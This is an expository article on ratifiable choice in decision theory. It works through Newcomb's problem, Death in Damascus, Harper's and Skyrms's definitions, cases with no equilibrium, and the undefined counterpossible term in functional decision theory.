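# Decision theories that require a choice to be in equilibrium, and whether they count as formalised

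## Choices that are evidence about their own consequences

Decision theory studies how a rational agent chooses among options when she is unsure of their outcomes. On most versions, she should pick the option with the best average outcome. Some versions also require that the choice still look best once she takes into account that she is making it. Philosophers call such a choice ratifiable. Ratifiability is similar to equilibrium in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on everyone's choices.

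The equilibrium requirement makes no difference to most everyday choices, but it matters when a choice is itself evidence about how it will turn out. Many of the examples philosophers use to study such choices involve beings who predict what people will do.

### Options, states and two kinds of average

A decision problem consists of options, states, payoffs and credences. Options are the things the agent can do, and states are ways the world might be that she cannot influence. A payoff is a number for how good it is for her to take a given option in a given state. Credences are the probabilities she gives to claims, which can include claims about what she will choose.

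Suppose she is wondering whether to carry an umbrella, and her credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying it is worth 5 to her if it rains and 3 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 6 in the dry. The average for carrying is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6, and the average for leaving is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so she should leave it. This kind of average is the causal expected utility of an option:

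U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here A is the option, the sum runs over the states K, P(K) is her credence in K, and u(A, K) is the payoff of A in K. The evidential expected value of an option differs only in the weights:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

P(K | A) is the probability of K given that she chooses A. In the umbrella case U and V are equal, because carrying an umbrella is not evidence about the weather. They differ when choosing an option is evidence of some state but does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates evidence without causation with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next but does not cause it.

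The letters U and V come from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. Gibbard and Harper defined U using the agent's credences in conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then K would obtain", an idea Robert Stalnaker had suggested to David Lewis in a 1972 letter. When she cannot influence the states, her credence in the conditional equals her credence in K, which gives the formula above. Skyrms uses this simpler form in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990).

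Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent maximises U. Evidential decision theory is the view that she maximises V.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all of this.

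| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that dollars measure how much she cares. Then:

- V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. For U, let p be her credence that the predictor expected one box. This is a single number, the same for both options, since nothing she does now can alter a forecast that is already in the past:

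- U(one box) = 1,000,000 × p
- U(two boxes) = 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Whatever p is, taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, and a causal decision theorist takes both.

This does not require a near-perfect predictor. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, pointed out in his chapter *Decision* that V favours one box when the probability of a one-box forecast is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. With these payoffs, a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is good enough.

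Defenders of one-boxing mostly argue that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The contents of the box are settled before the agent chooses, and a one-boxer who finds a million dollars would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They can grant that it would have been wise to become disposed to one-box beforehand and still hold that two-boxing is rational at the moment of choice.

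The conflict also arises in cases without predictors. Jeffrey discussed one based on the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the late 1950s urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines its bearers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad variant of the gene has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. With the good variant, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. If her credence in having the bad variant is 0.3, the probability of cancer is about 9% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits, because quitting is evidence that she has the good variant, though it does nothing to prevent cancer. By V, quitting is better by 1.8 units on Jeffrey's scale of payoffs. Yet if she found out which variant she had, continuing would be better, by 4.2 units with the bad variant and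 4.96 with the good one, because quitting would no longer be evidence about her risk of cancer.

### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory gives a steady answer in Newcomb's problem, but Gibbard and Harper also described a case in which it does not. They adapted the case, now called *Death in Damascus*, from an old story that Somerset Maugham had used in a play. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus, since their appointment was in Aleppo.

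Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows how Death works. Death goes by an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man therefore regards being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that his appointment is in Damascus, and likewise for Aleppo. Let dying have a payoff of −10 and surviving a payoff of 0.

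| | The book states Damascus | The book states Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −10 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −10 |

Suppose again that the predictions are right 90% of the time. If the man settles on staying in Damascus, his credence that the book states Damascus becomes 0.9, so U(Damascus) = 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and U(Aleppo) = 0.1 × (−10) = −1. Aleppo looks far better, so he settles on Aleppo instead. Now his credence that the book states Aleppo is 0.9, the two utilities swap, and he wishes he were staying in Damascus.

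Merely leaning towards one city is enough to start this. If he thinks it 60% likely that he will stay, his credence that the book states Damascus is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so U(Damascus) = −5.8 and U(Aleppo) = −4.2, which favours leaving. The two cities tie, at −5 each, only when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or leave.

An evidential decision theorist does not face this problem, because V(Damascus) and V(Aleppo) both stay at −9, so either city is acceptable. The problem, which philosophers call decision instability, arises because U depends on the man's credences about the state, and those credences shift as he makes up his mind.

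### Jeffrey's maxim

Jeffrey proposed his remedy in 1983 with Newcomb's problem in mind. The first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965) contained the theory on which agents maximise V, which he valued partly because it didn't use the notion of causation. But he came to think that two-boxing was right, and maximising V means taking one box. In the second edition he added a maxim, which Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, sums up as an instruction to make decisions one can ratify after making them. The philosopher James Joyce, in his biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, paraphrases it more loosely as an instruction to choose for the person you expect to be once you have chosen.

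To apply the maxim to Newcomb's problem, the agent first imagines having decided on one box. The forecast was then very probably "one box", so her credence that the million is there is 0.9. With that credence, she expects 900,000 from one box and 901,000 from two, so she would regret her decision. If she imagines having decided on two boxes, her credence in the million drops to 0.1. She then expects 100,000 from one box and 101,000 from two, so she would stand by her decision. Two-boxing is the only choice she can endorse after making it, even though she expects to end up much poorer than a one-boxer.

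These calculations keep the credence fixed at 0.9 or 0.1 while comparing the two acts, and Jeffrey needed to justify that without appealing to causes. He did so by separating the decision from the act. He assumed that once the agent knows what she has decided, performing the act gives her no further information about the forecast. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes conservative revisions of evidential decision theory, meant to secure two-boxing while keeping to the theory's evidential spirit, and Jeffrey's was one of them.

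Ratifiability did not succeed as a solution to Newcomb's problem. People sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do, and when this is possible, the act can still be evidence about the prediction even given the decision. Bas van Fraassen put a case of this kind to Jeffrey, with a prisoner and her clone in place of the agent and the predictor. Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a solution and later argued that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. Skyrms adds that defining ratifiability precisely requires first separating acts from the states they do not influence, which takes causal judgement. This seriously undermines the original motive, since Jeffrey hoped to leave causation out.

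Causal decision theorists also adopted the maxim, although they did not need it to recommend two-boxing. They needed an answer to cases like the one in Damascus, where the act with the highest U changes as the agent makes up her mind. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, credits Jeffrey with first seeing that a rational agent must judge each act from a point of view that takes its performance into account, and he holds that both camps should accept this. Rabinowicz disagrees, arguing that whether a choice would be stable gives the agent no reason for or against it.

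### The likeness to a Nash equilibrium

The man in Damascus is in much the same position as a player in matching pennies. Two people each lay down a penny at the same moment. The first player keeps both coins if the sides match, and the second player keeps them if they differ. If both show heads, for example, the second player would have won with tails. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so one player always wishes they had chosen differently.

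A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium if the players can only pick a side, but it has one if they can toss their coins. Heads and tails each win half the time against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, so picking either side, or tossing, gives an average of zero. Neither player can therefore do better by changing strategy when both toss.

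Showing heads is a pure option because it involves no randomising. Tossing the coin is a mixed option, which selects among pure options with fixed probabilities. These probabilities can be unequal, as when someone rolls a die and shows heads only on a six. Choosing a mixed option is different from being undecided, because someone who tosses a coin and abides by the result has decided to toss it.

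Death in Damascus has the structure of matching pennies, with Death trying to match the man's city and the man trying to avoid a match, except that only the man is still choosing. Death's book is already complete, but the man's credence about which city it lists changes with his own decision. He therefore responds to his own choice much as a player in a game responds to an opponent's. A choice is ratifiable if the best response to having made it is to stick with it. Economists have arrived at the same idea, which Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin wrote about in 2006 as "personal equilibrium".

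A coin can also help the man. If he decides to let a fair coin pick the city, and nobody can predict how it will land, he has a 50% chance of survival whatever the book states, for an average of −5. If deciding to toss also leaves him thinking the two appointments equally likely, going straight to either city is worth −5 as well. Neither is better than tossing, so he can still endorse the toss after choosing it.

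This depends on details that the story does not guarantee, such as the man having a coin. Skyrms points out that randomising might lower the agent's payoff, or that the predictor might foresee that the agent will randomise, or even foresee the result. If tossing the coin lowers the man's payoff by one unit, it is worth −6, against −5 for going to either city without tossing, and he can no longer endorse it. If Death can foresee how the coin will land, tossing it protects the man no better than choosing a city himself.

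Without a suitable mixed option, the maxim leaves the agent with nothing to choose. Schwarz (2014), in *Back to ratificationism?*, gives an example in which this is especially awkward. An agent may open either a black box or a white box. If an almost perfect predictor expected her to open the black box, the black box contains $2 and the white one $1,000,000. If the predictor expected her to open the white box, the black box contains $1,000 and the white one $1. Whichever box she settles on, she becomes nearly sure that the other contains more money. She can therefore endorse neither choice, and a maxim that permits only choices she can endorse gives her no advice, even though she must open a box to get any money.

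Schwarz notes in partial defence that every existing decision theory gives no answer in some cases, such as those where expected utilities are undefined. But the Damascus and two-box cases have two options, two states and ordinary finite payoffs, and causal decision theorists wanted the maxim for cases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what to do in them as an open problem. It is unclear whether anyone has fully stated a theory that requires a choice to be in equilibrium, since some decision problems contain no equilibrium.

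## What it takes for a decision theory to count as formalised

An exact theory can still have no answer to some problems. The rules of sudoku define precisely which completed grids are correct, but a badly set puzzle may have no correct grid, or several, and the rules include no method for finding one. Theories that require a ratifiable choice can have similar gaps, and whether they count as formalised depends on which of these gaps a formalised theory is allowed to have.

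### Conditions, rules and procedures

A condition is something that an option meets or fails. Ratifiability is a condition, and Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, wrote it as an inequality. Let U_A(A′) be the causal expected utility of option A′, worked out with the credences the agent has on the assumption that she chooses A. Then:

A is ratifiable if and only if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(A′) for every option A′

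A decision rule takes a decision problem and returns the set of options the agent may choose. Harper turned his condition into a rule by having the agent choose from her ratifiable options, "if there are any", one with the highest causal expected utility by her present credences. A rule is complete on a class of problems if it returns at least one option for every problem in the class.

Skyrms proposed a step-by-step procedure for reaching an answer. The agent shifts her credence towards whichever option currently looks better, recalculates the utilities, and repeats this until her credences stop changing.

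When an agent maximises expected utility over a finite list of options, the condition, the rule and the procedure are hard to tell apart. She calculates the expected utility of each option and takes the largest, which always exists because the list is finite. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that the equation for evidential decision theory can be read as a constraint or as a series of steps someone could program into a machine.

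An equilibrium requirement can define which options are permissible without giving the agent a way to find one, because the expected utilities of her options change with the option she imagines choosing. The man in Damascus can check both cities by calculating four expected utilities, two for each city he imagines settling on, but neither city meets the requirement. If he can also randomise, he has infinitely many options and cannot check them one by one. Even if he can prove that one of them meets the requirement, he might not know which.

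### Five tests

A decision theory that is formalised in the fullest sense would pass five tests:

1. Definition: every term in the theory has a definition based on the inputs, so that two people who start from the same inputs get the same answer.
2. Existence: there is at least one answer for every problem in the class the theory is meant to cover.
3. Selection: if several options qualify, the theory either narrows them down or allows the agent to pick any of them.
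4. Feasibility: the answer is something the agent can do.
5. Reachability: some series of steps leads from the inputs to the answer.

Even a standard theory can leave an option's value undefined. V uses the probability of a state given an option, which normally involves dividing by the probability of the option. If the agent is certain that she will not choose the option, this means dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by ignoring options that have probability zero. An agent who is certain how many boxes she will take in Newcomb's problem then takes that many, whatever the payoffs. Halpern (2018) points out in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that ratifiability needs only the agent's credences in the states given each option. He finds it more reasonable to take these as inputs than to start from credences about what she will choose.

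Whether a decision theory always permits at least one option depends on the class of problems. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, she has no best option, so even plain maximisation permits nothing unless the class excludes such cases. Death in Damascus shows that Harper's rule is incomplete on problems with only two pure options. The rule is complete on the finite problems covered by Halpern's theorem, in which randomising carries no penalty and gives the agent no special evidence about the states.

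Suppose a nearly perfect predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If it expected the agent to open the left box, it put $10 there, and if it expected her to open the right box, it put $20 there. She cannot randomise. Both boxes are ratifiable, because whichever she settles on, she expects the other to be empty. Under Harper's rule, she selects between them using her credences before she settles on either. If she is 80% confident that the predictor expected left, the left box is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 and the right box 0.2 × $20 = $4, so she must open the left one. The rule therefore gives an answer, though it may be a bad one, since she would expect more money after settling on the right box.

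Feasibility depends on what counts as an option. Schwarz (2020) holds that an agent's options should contain no information she is unsure of. By this standard, driving to work is not an option for someone who doubts that her car will start, though she can try to start it. Indecision raises a related problem. If the answer for the man in Damascus is that he should be 50% confident of staying, this describes his beliefs but does not determine where he will be tomorrow.

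No theory passes a strict version of the reachability test. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that solving their equations for evidential, causal and functional decision theory would be intractable with a realistic model of the world. A weaker version allows unlimited computing power, and the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes the goal of formalising decisions in those terms. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* idealises further by assuming an agent who already knows everything that reasoning alone can establish, so calculation gives her no new information and she does not need a procedure.

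### Whether a theory may give no answer

Philosophers disagree most about whether a decision theory must always have an option to recommend. Harper was content for his rule to give no recommendation when no option is ratifiable, and he called such cases "genuinely pathological". He also thought it right for ratifiability to override the usual instruction to maximise U. Committing to an unratifiable option gives an agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

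This was a small concession if such cases are rare, and Harper argued that many apparent ones disappear once the agent can randomise. One of his examples comes from Reed Richter, who meant it as an objection to causal decision theory. You and a partner each choose between two options, and you expect your partner to choose whatever you choose. Your payoffs are:

| | Partner chooses the first | Partner chooses the second |
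|---|---|---|
| You choose the first | 10 | 100 |
| You choose the second | 100 | −1,000 |

Richter held that you should choose the first option, to avoid the heavy loss. But neither option is ratifiable. If you settle on the first, you expect your partner to do the same, and the second option then looks better because it would give you 100 instead of 10. If you settle on the second, the first looks better, since you would expect 100 from it and −1,000 from the second.

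Harper assumes that your partner will also copy any mixed option you choose. If you both use a mix that gives the first option probability x, the first option is worth 10x + 100(1 − x) and the second is worth 100x − 1,000(1 − x). These values are equal, at about 16.8, when x is about 0.924, so this mix is ratifiable. It is also worth more than the 10 you would expect from settling on the first option. Harper concludes that the instability of the pure options is not pathological, because the mix is the right choice.

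Halpern objects to Harper's use of the word "pathological". He argues that randomising takes mental effort and so plausibly lowers the agent's payoff, in which case there may be no ratifiable option. He compares this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that he studied with Rafael Pass, in which a player who randomises receives a small penalty. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose each action a third of the time, but with any such penalty, however small, there is no equilibrium. Before the penalty, the payoff of a mix is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so the best of those actions does at least as well as the mix, and strictly better once the penalty is subtracted. Neither player would therefore randomise in equilibrium, but if both choose single actions, at least one of them could do better by switching.

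Halpern defines ratifiability precisely and proves a theorem about when ratifiable options exist. Cases where no option is ratifiable do not trouble him much, because he agrees with Joyce that the agent should choose what causal decision theory prescribes, even if she regrets it later. He thinks these cases are a problem for those who hold that a rational choice must be ratifiable, because they need to explain what the agent should do in such cases.

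Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), accepts a requirement of this kind but is troubled that it leaves some decision problems without an answer. He wants decision theory to provide "an instruction for building an ideal agent" that covers as many cases as possible. One of his examples is a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts straightforward decisions with only 60% accuracy, but always foresees where an undecided person will end up. The man has a 40% chance of survival if he decides on a city, and none if he remains undecided. But neither city is ratifiable, because if he decides on Aleppo, going there is worth −6 and staying in Damascus is worth −4, and the reverse holds if he decides on Damascus. Indecision is not stable either, since an undecided man thinks that going straight to either city would give him a 50% chance of survival.

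This is a stronger case against giving no answer than the original story. In the original, the two cities are equally good, so a man without advice loses little by picking one on a whim. Here he has an excellent reason to avoid indecision, but a theory that gives no answer doesn't recommend avoiding it.

Schwarz lists several possible responses, which differ mathematically. If every option is forbidden, the rule returns the empty set. If decision theory does not apply to the problem, the rule returns no set at all, which is closest to Harper's position. If it is indeterminate what is permitted, no single set is the correct output. A backup rule would return a non-empty set, and Schwarz considers some candidates for this rule without settling on one.

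The first three responses are not enough for someone building an agent, because the agent will do something whatever the rule returns. If a machine in Damascus receives no instruction, it stays there, which is one of the two options. Its behaviour then depends on a default that was not evaluated under the theory.

If a theory counts the agent's credences about her own choice as an answer, it passes the existence test, but the feasibility test becomes harder to pass. In a comment on Schwarz's post, a reader he addresses as Dmitri observes that such a theory always has an equilibrium, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. But suppose remaining undecided is a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is waiting. There is an equilibrium in which the man gives this option no credence and gives each city 50%. A man with these credences seems to be undecided, so the theory both requires indecision and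 forbids it. Dmitri concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but replies that any theory that allows indecision as a solution must account for its disadvantages.

### A precise definition with an empty answer

Game theory offers a good comparison for the claim that a theory with missing answers has not been formalised. In a cooperative game, players can form groups, called coalitions, and divide what the group earns. The inputs are the players and a number v(S) for what each coalition S can earn by itself. The core is the set of ways to divide the earnings of all the players so that no coalition could do better by leaving. If x_i is the share of player i, a division is in the core when:

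- the shares of all the players add up to v(N), where N is the coalition of everyone
- for every coalition S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S)

Suppose three people can divide one unit of money by majority vote. Any two of them can take the whole unit, so each pair can earn 1, as can all three together, while a person alone earns 0. A division in the core would have to satisfy:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
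- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the shares must total at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty.

No agreement lasts. If each person gets a third, two of them can break away and take half each. The person left out can then offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both, and the new outsider can make a counter-offer. The man in Damascus has a similar problem, because deciding on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other.

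The definition of the core works here, and it lets us prove that no stable division exists. Under the same definition, an equal split would be stable if each pair could earn only 0.6, because every pair would already get two thirds and could not gain by leaving. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently worked out exactly which games have a non-empty core. When the core is empty, game theorists also use other solutions, such as the nucleolus, which gives each person a third in the majority game.

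If no option is ratifiable, that is a definite result about the decision problem, so it does not show that the theory contains an undefined term. The comparison with the core is less helpful as a defence of Harper's rule. An economist can report that the core, the set of stable divisions, is empty without having to divide any money, but an agent who consults a decision rule still has to act. Ratifiability can therefore be fully defined while a rule based on it is incomplete.

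### A theory with an undefined term

Functional decision theory has a different kind of gap. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts that output. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for the output "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes", so she takes one box.

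The theory also gives an answer in the Death in Damascus case. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek considers a version in which fleeing to Aleppo would leave the man exhausted. Death's book probably matches whatever the man's procedure outputs, so he may as well stay and have a peaceful evening. Each output has a single value and the man picks the output whose value is highest, so he doesn't need to look for an equilibrium.

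That value is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the decision procedure as a mathematical function, so logic fixes its output for any given input. To evaluate any other output, the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible, much as if she supposed that 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the theory, gives the example of a man who considers both "if I stay in Damascus, Death will find me here" and "if I go to Aleppo, Death will find me there". MIRI explains that only one of these events is logically possible once his decision procedure and circumstances are fully specified.

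Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They first write the theory using an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's probabilities as if a given logical sentence were true, but they admit it is "not clear how to define" this operator.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz explains why ordinary mathematical reasoning can't determine what would happen if an agent's procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Mathematicians often suppose something false and derive a contradiction from it, but anything follows from a contradiction. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars, so two-boxing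 would have no definite expected value.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid defining the operator by adding another input, a graph showing how a change in the procedure's output would affect everything else. They can then use a method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it in the graph. With the graph supplied, the theory is a step-by-step procedure that always has an answer when there are finitely many options.

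Causal decision theory needs a graph of causes and effects, much as functional decision theory needs a graph of dependencies. The calculations are alike, but Pearl also gave an account of how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for the dependencies in functional decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that a satisfactory formalisation of updateless decision theory, a related proposal, seems to require a deeper understanding of impossible suppositions.

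Kocurek is more optimistic. Most people do not know their own decision procedure, so they can suppose that they have one with a different output, which is a possible situation. The problem remains for an agent who is certain which procedure it uses, as an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be. For such agents, he suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, but he acknowledges that this is not a complete theory.

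This gap in functional decision theory affects practical cases as well as logical puzzles. Suppose a predictor forecasts choices from people's handwriting and is right 60% of the time. Two people who agree on the payoffs, and on the credences given each option, can calculate the same set of ratifiable options, even if that set is empty. To apply functional decision theory, they must also agree on whether a different output from the agent's procedure would have changed the forecast. If they disagree, they will draw different graphs, and the theory has no method for deciding which is correct.

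## How a ratifiable choice is defined

Jeffrey described ratifiability in words. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest estimated desirability, judged by "the probability matrix an agent thinks he would have if he finally decided" on that act. The matrix is a table of how likely each state is given each act.

Two readers could apply this wording to the same problem and get different answers. They might disagree about whether the agent should imagine having made the decision or having performed the act. They might also disagree about how to fill in the table for a decision she is certain she will not make. Skyrms notes that Jeffrey never precisely defined "ratifiable" within his own system.

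### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms's definition starts from the causal expected utility of one option on the supposition that the agent chooses another. For options A and B:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

U(B | A) is the expected payoff of option B, weighted by the credences the agent would have on learning that she chooses A. Option A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every option B. This is Harper's inequality with the weights written out. The economist Robert Aumann arrived at the same condition independently in 1987, while studying what follows when all players in a game know they are all rational.

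In Newcomb's problem, the definition gives the same four numbers as Jeffrey's maxim:

| | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she takes one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Supposing she takes two boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

She tests an option by comparing the numbers within its row, so only two-boxing passes. An evidential decision theorist instead compares 900,000 with 101,000, the values of each option on the supposition that she chooses it. U(A | A) always equals V(A).

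The definition relies on the credences she would have after choosing, which can favour a different option from the credences she has now. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, a shorter Swedish version of his paper *Ratificationism without Ratification*, gives an example with two travellers who want to meet. Each can go left, straight on or right. They meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right one. The payoffs for the first traveller are:

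| | Other goes left | Other goes straight | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Go straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers cannot communicate, but they think so alike that they nearly always make the same choice, usually left. Suppose the first traveller is now 70% confident that the other will go left, 20% that he will go right and 10% that he will go straight. Going right is then worth 0.7, going left 0.3 and going straight −0.4, so ordinary causal decision theory recommends going right. But if he decides to go right, he will expect the other to do the same, and going left will look better. If he decides to go left, going right will look better for the same reason. Only going straight is ratifiable, because if he decides on it he will expect to meet the other on the toll road, and no other option will look better.

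Rabinowicz thinks the traveller should choose using his present credences. Before choosing, the traveller thinks the other will probably go left, whatever he himself does. He can foresee that deciding to go right would make him believe otherwise, and that this belief would be justified, but he now expects it to be false. Rabinowicz sees no reason to base a choice on beliefs one expects to be false. He still gave ratifiability some weight at the time, but by 1988 he no longer did.

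### Why the states must be causal

Skyrms took one part of his definition from Jeffrey and the other from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory separates acts, states and consequences. Savage gave probabilities only to states, so his theory contains no probability of a state given an act. Jeffrey's theory has such probabilities because it treats acts, states and consequences alike as propositions with probabilities, but it has no special category for states that the agent cannot influence.

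The definition gives the wrong answer without that category. Suppose someone divides Newcomb's problem according to whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

"The predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" are not states in the required sense, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's choice determines whether it was right. If they are treated as states, the probability that the predictor is right is 0.9 whichever option she chooses. One box is then worth 900,000 and two boxes 101,000, whichever choice is supposed, so the formula makes one-boxing ratifiable and two-boxing unratifiable.

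To find the correct division, the agent needs to know what her choice can affect, which is the kind of causal question Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Even listing the options takes causal judgement, because an option is something she can make true if she pleases. Skyrms points out that once she has identified suitable states, she can find the best option more simply by maximising U.

### Supposing the decision or supposing the act

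Skyrms has the agent suppose that she performs A. Jeffrey had her suppose that she decides on A, and then compare the acts she might go on to perform by their evidential expected value. As Rabinowicz explains, when Jeffrey evaluates act B on the supposition that she has decided on A, the weight for state K is:

P(K | she decides on A and does B)

Skyrms uses the same weights, P(K | A), for every act he compares, whereas Jeffrey's weights can change from one act to the next. Jeffrey assumes, however, that the decision "screens off" the act, meaning that once the decision is known, the act gives no further information about the state. On that assumption his weights also stay the same, and the two definitions agree provided that deciding on A is as good a sign of the state as doing A.

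Jeffrey's version requires every act to have some chance of following every decision, including a decision to do something else. If an agent could not decide on A and then do B, the probability of her doing so would be zero, and the weight would be undefined. Rabinowicz doubts that this requirement is always met. He wonders whether, after a final decision to stay at home, he could end up at the cinema without having changed his mind. If he could not, Jeffrey's definition makes the decision to stay at home neither ratifiable nor unratifiable.

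Yet failures can also make Jeffrey's version give the wrong answer. Sobel works through the case that van Fraassen put to Jeffrey, in which a prisoner expects her clone to act as she does. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign:

| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is better for her whatever the clone does, and Jeffrey wanted his maxim to recommend it. The maxim does so if her decision screens off her act from the clone's, meaning that once she has decided, her act is no further evidence of what the clone will do. If she has decided to confess, she is nearly sure that the clone will confess too, so confessing is worth about −4 and staying silent about −10. If she has decided to stay silent, she expects about 0 from confessing and −1 from silence, so she cannot ratify silence.

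Van Fraassen supposed instead that whatever might stop her from carrying out her decision would probably affect the clone in the same way. If she decides to confess but stays silent, the clone has probably stayed silent too. Given that she has decided to confess, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so confessing is no longer ratifiable. Silence is ratifiable for the same reason.

Skyrms's definition still supports confessing in this case. Supposing she confesses, the clone almost certainly confesses too, and the definition uses that probability to evaluate both options.

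Skyrms's formula can also handle the objection that she might be able to choose only a decision, since what she does afterwards is partly outside her control. The decisions are then the options, and possible interference is part of the state. Suppose the clone always makes the same decision as she does, and there is a 1% chance that something reverses what both of them do. If she supposes that she decides to confess, that decision is worth 0.99 × (−4) + 0.01 × (−1) = −3.97, while deciding to stay silent would be worth 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 0 = −9.9. Deciding to confess is therefore ratifiable. Deciding to stay silent is not, because if she supposes that she decides to stay silent, that decision is worth −1.03, while deciding to confess would be worth −0.1.

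Sobel thinks van Fraassen's case is possible but contrived, because it is hard to imagine an accident that would happen to both prisoners without changing either one's mind. He offers what he considers a more natural case, in which a man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. The man also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too quickly for him to notice, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if this signal influences him. His going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, though he thinks he is very unlikely to go.

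If he supposes that he has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn. He would still be nearly sure if he then failed to go, since the likely causes of that failure, such as a stroke, have nothing to do with popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable. If he supposes that he has decided to stay but goes anyway, the signal has probably influenced him, so there probably is popcorn. Going then looks better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable. Under Jeffrey's maxim, he should therefore go to the lobby for popcorn, even though he is nearly sure that there is none.

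Skyrms's definition only partly succeeds here. If the man supposes that he stays, he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and going would be a wasted trip, so staying is ratifiable. But going is also ratifiable, because if he supposes that he goes, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn. Under Harper's rule, he would choose between the two by his present credences, which favour staying.

### Options with probability zero

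Skyrms proved a result that makes it hard to avoid the problem of dividing by zero, which arises when an agent is certain that she will not choose an option. Suppose an agent knows that she will learn something, or simply think for a while, and then maximise U. Suppose she also knows which option she will choose in each case, including how she will break ties. Then she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable option.

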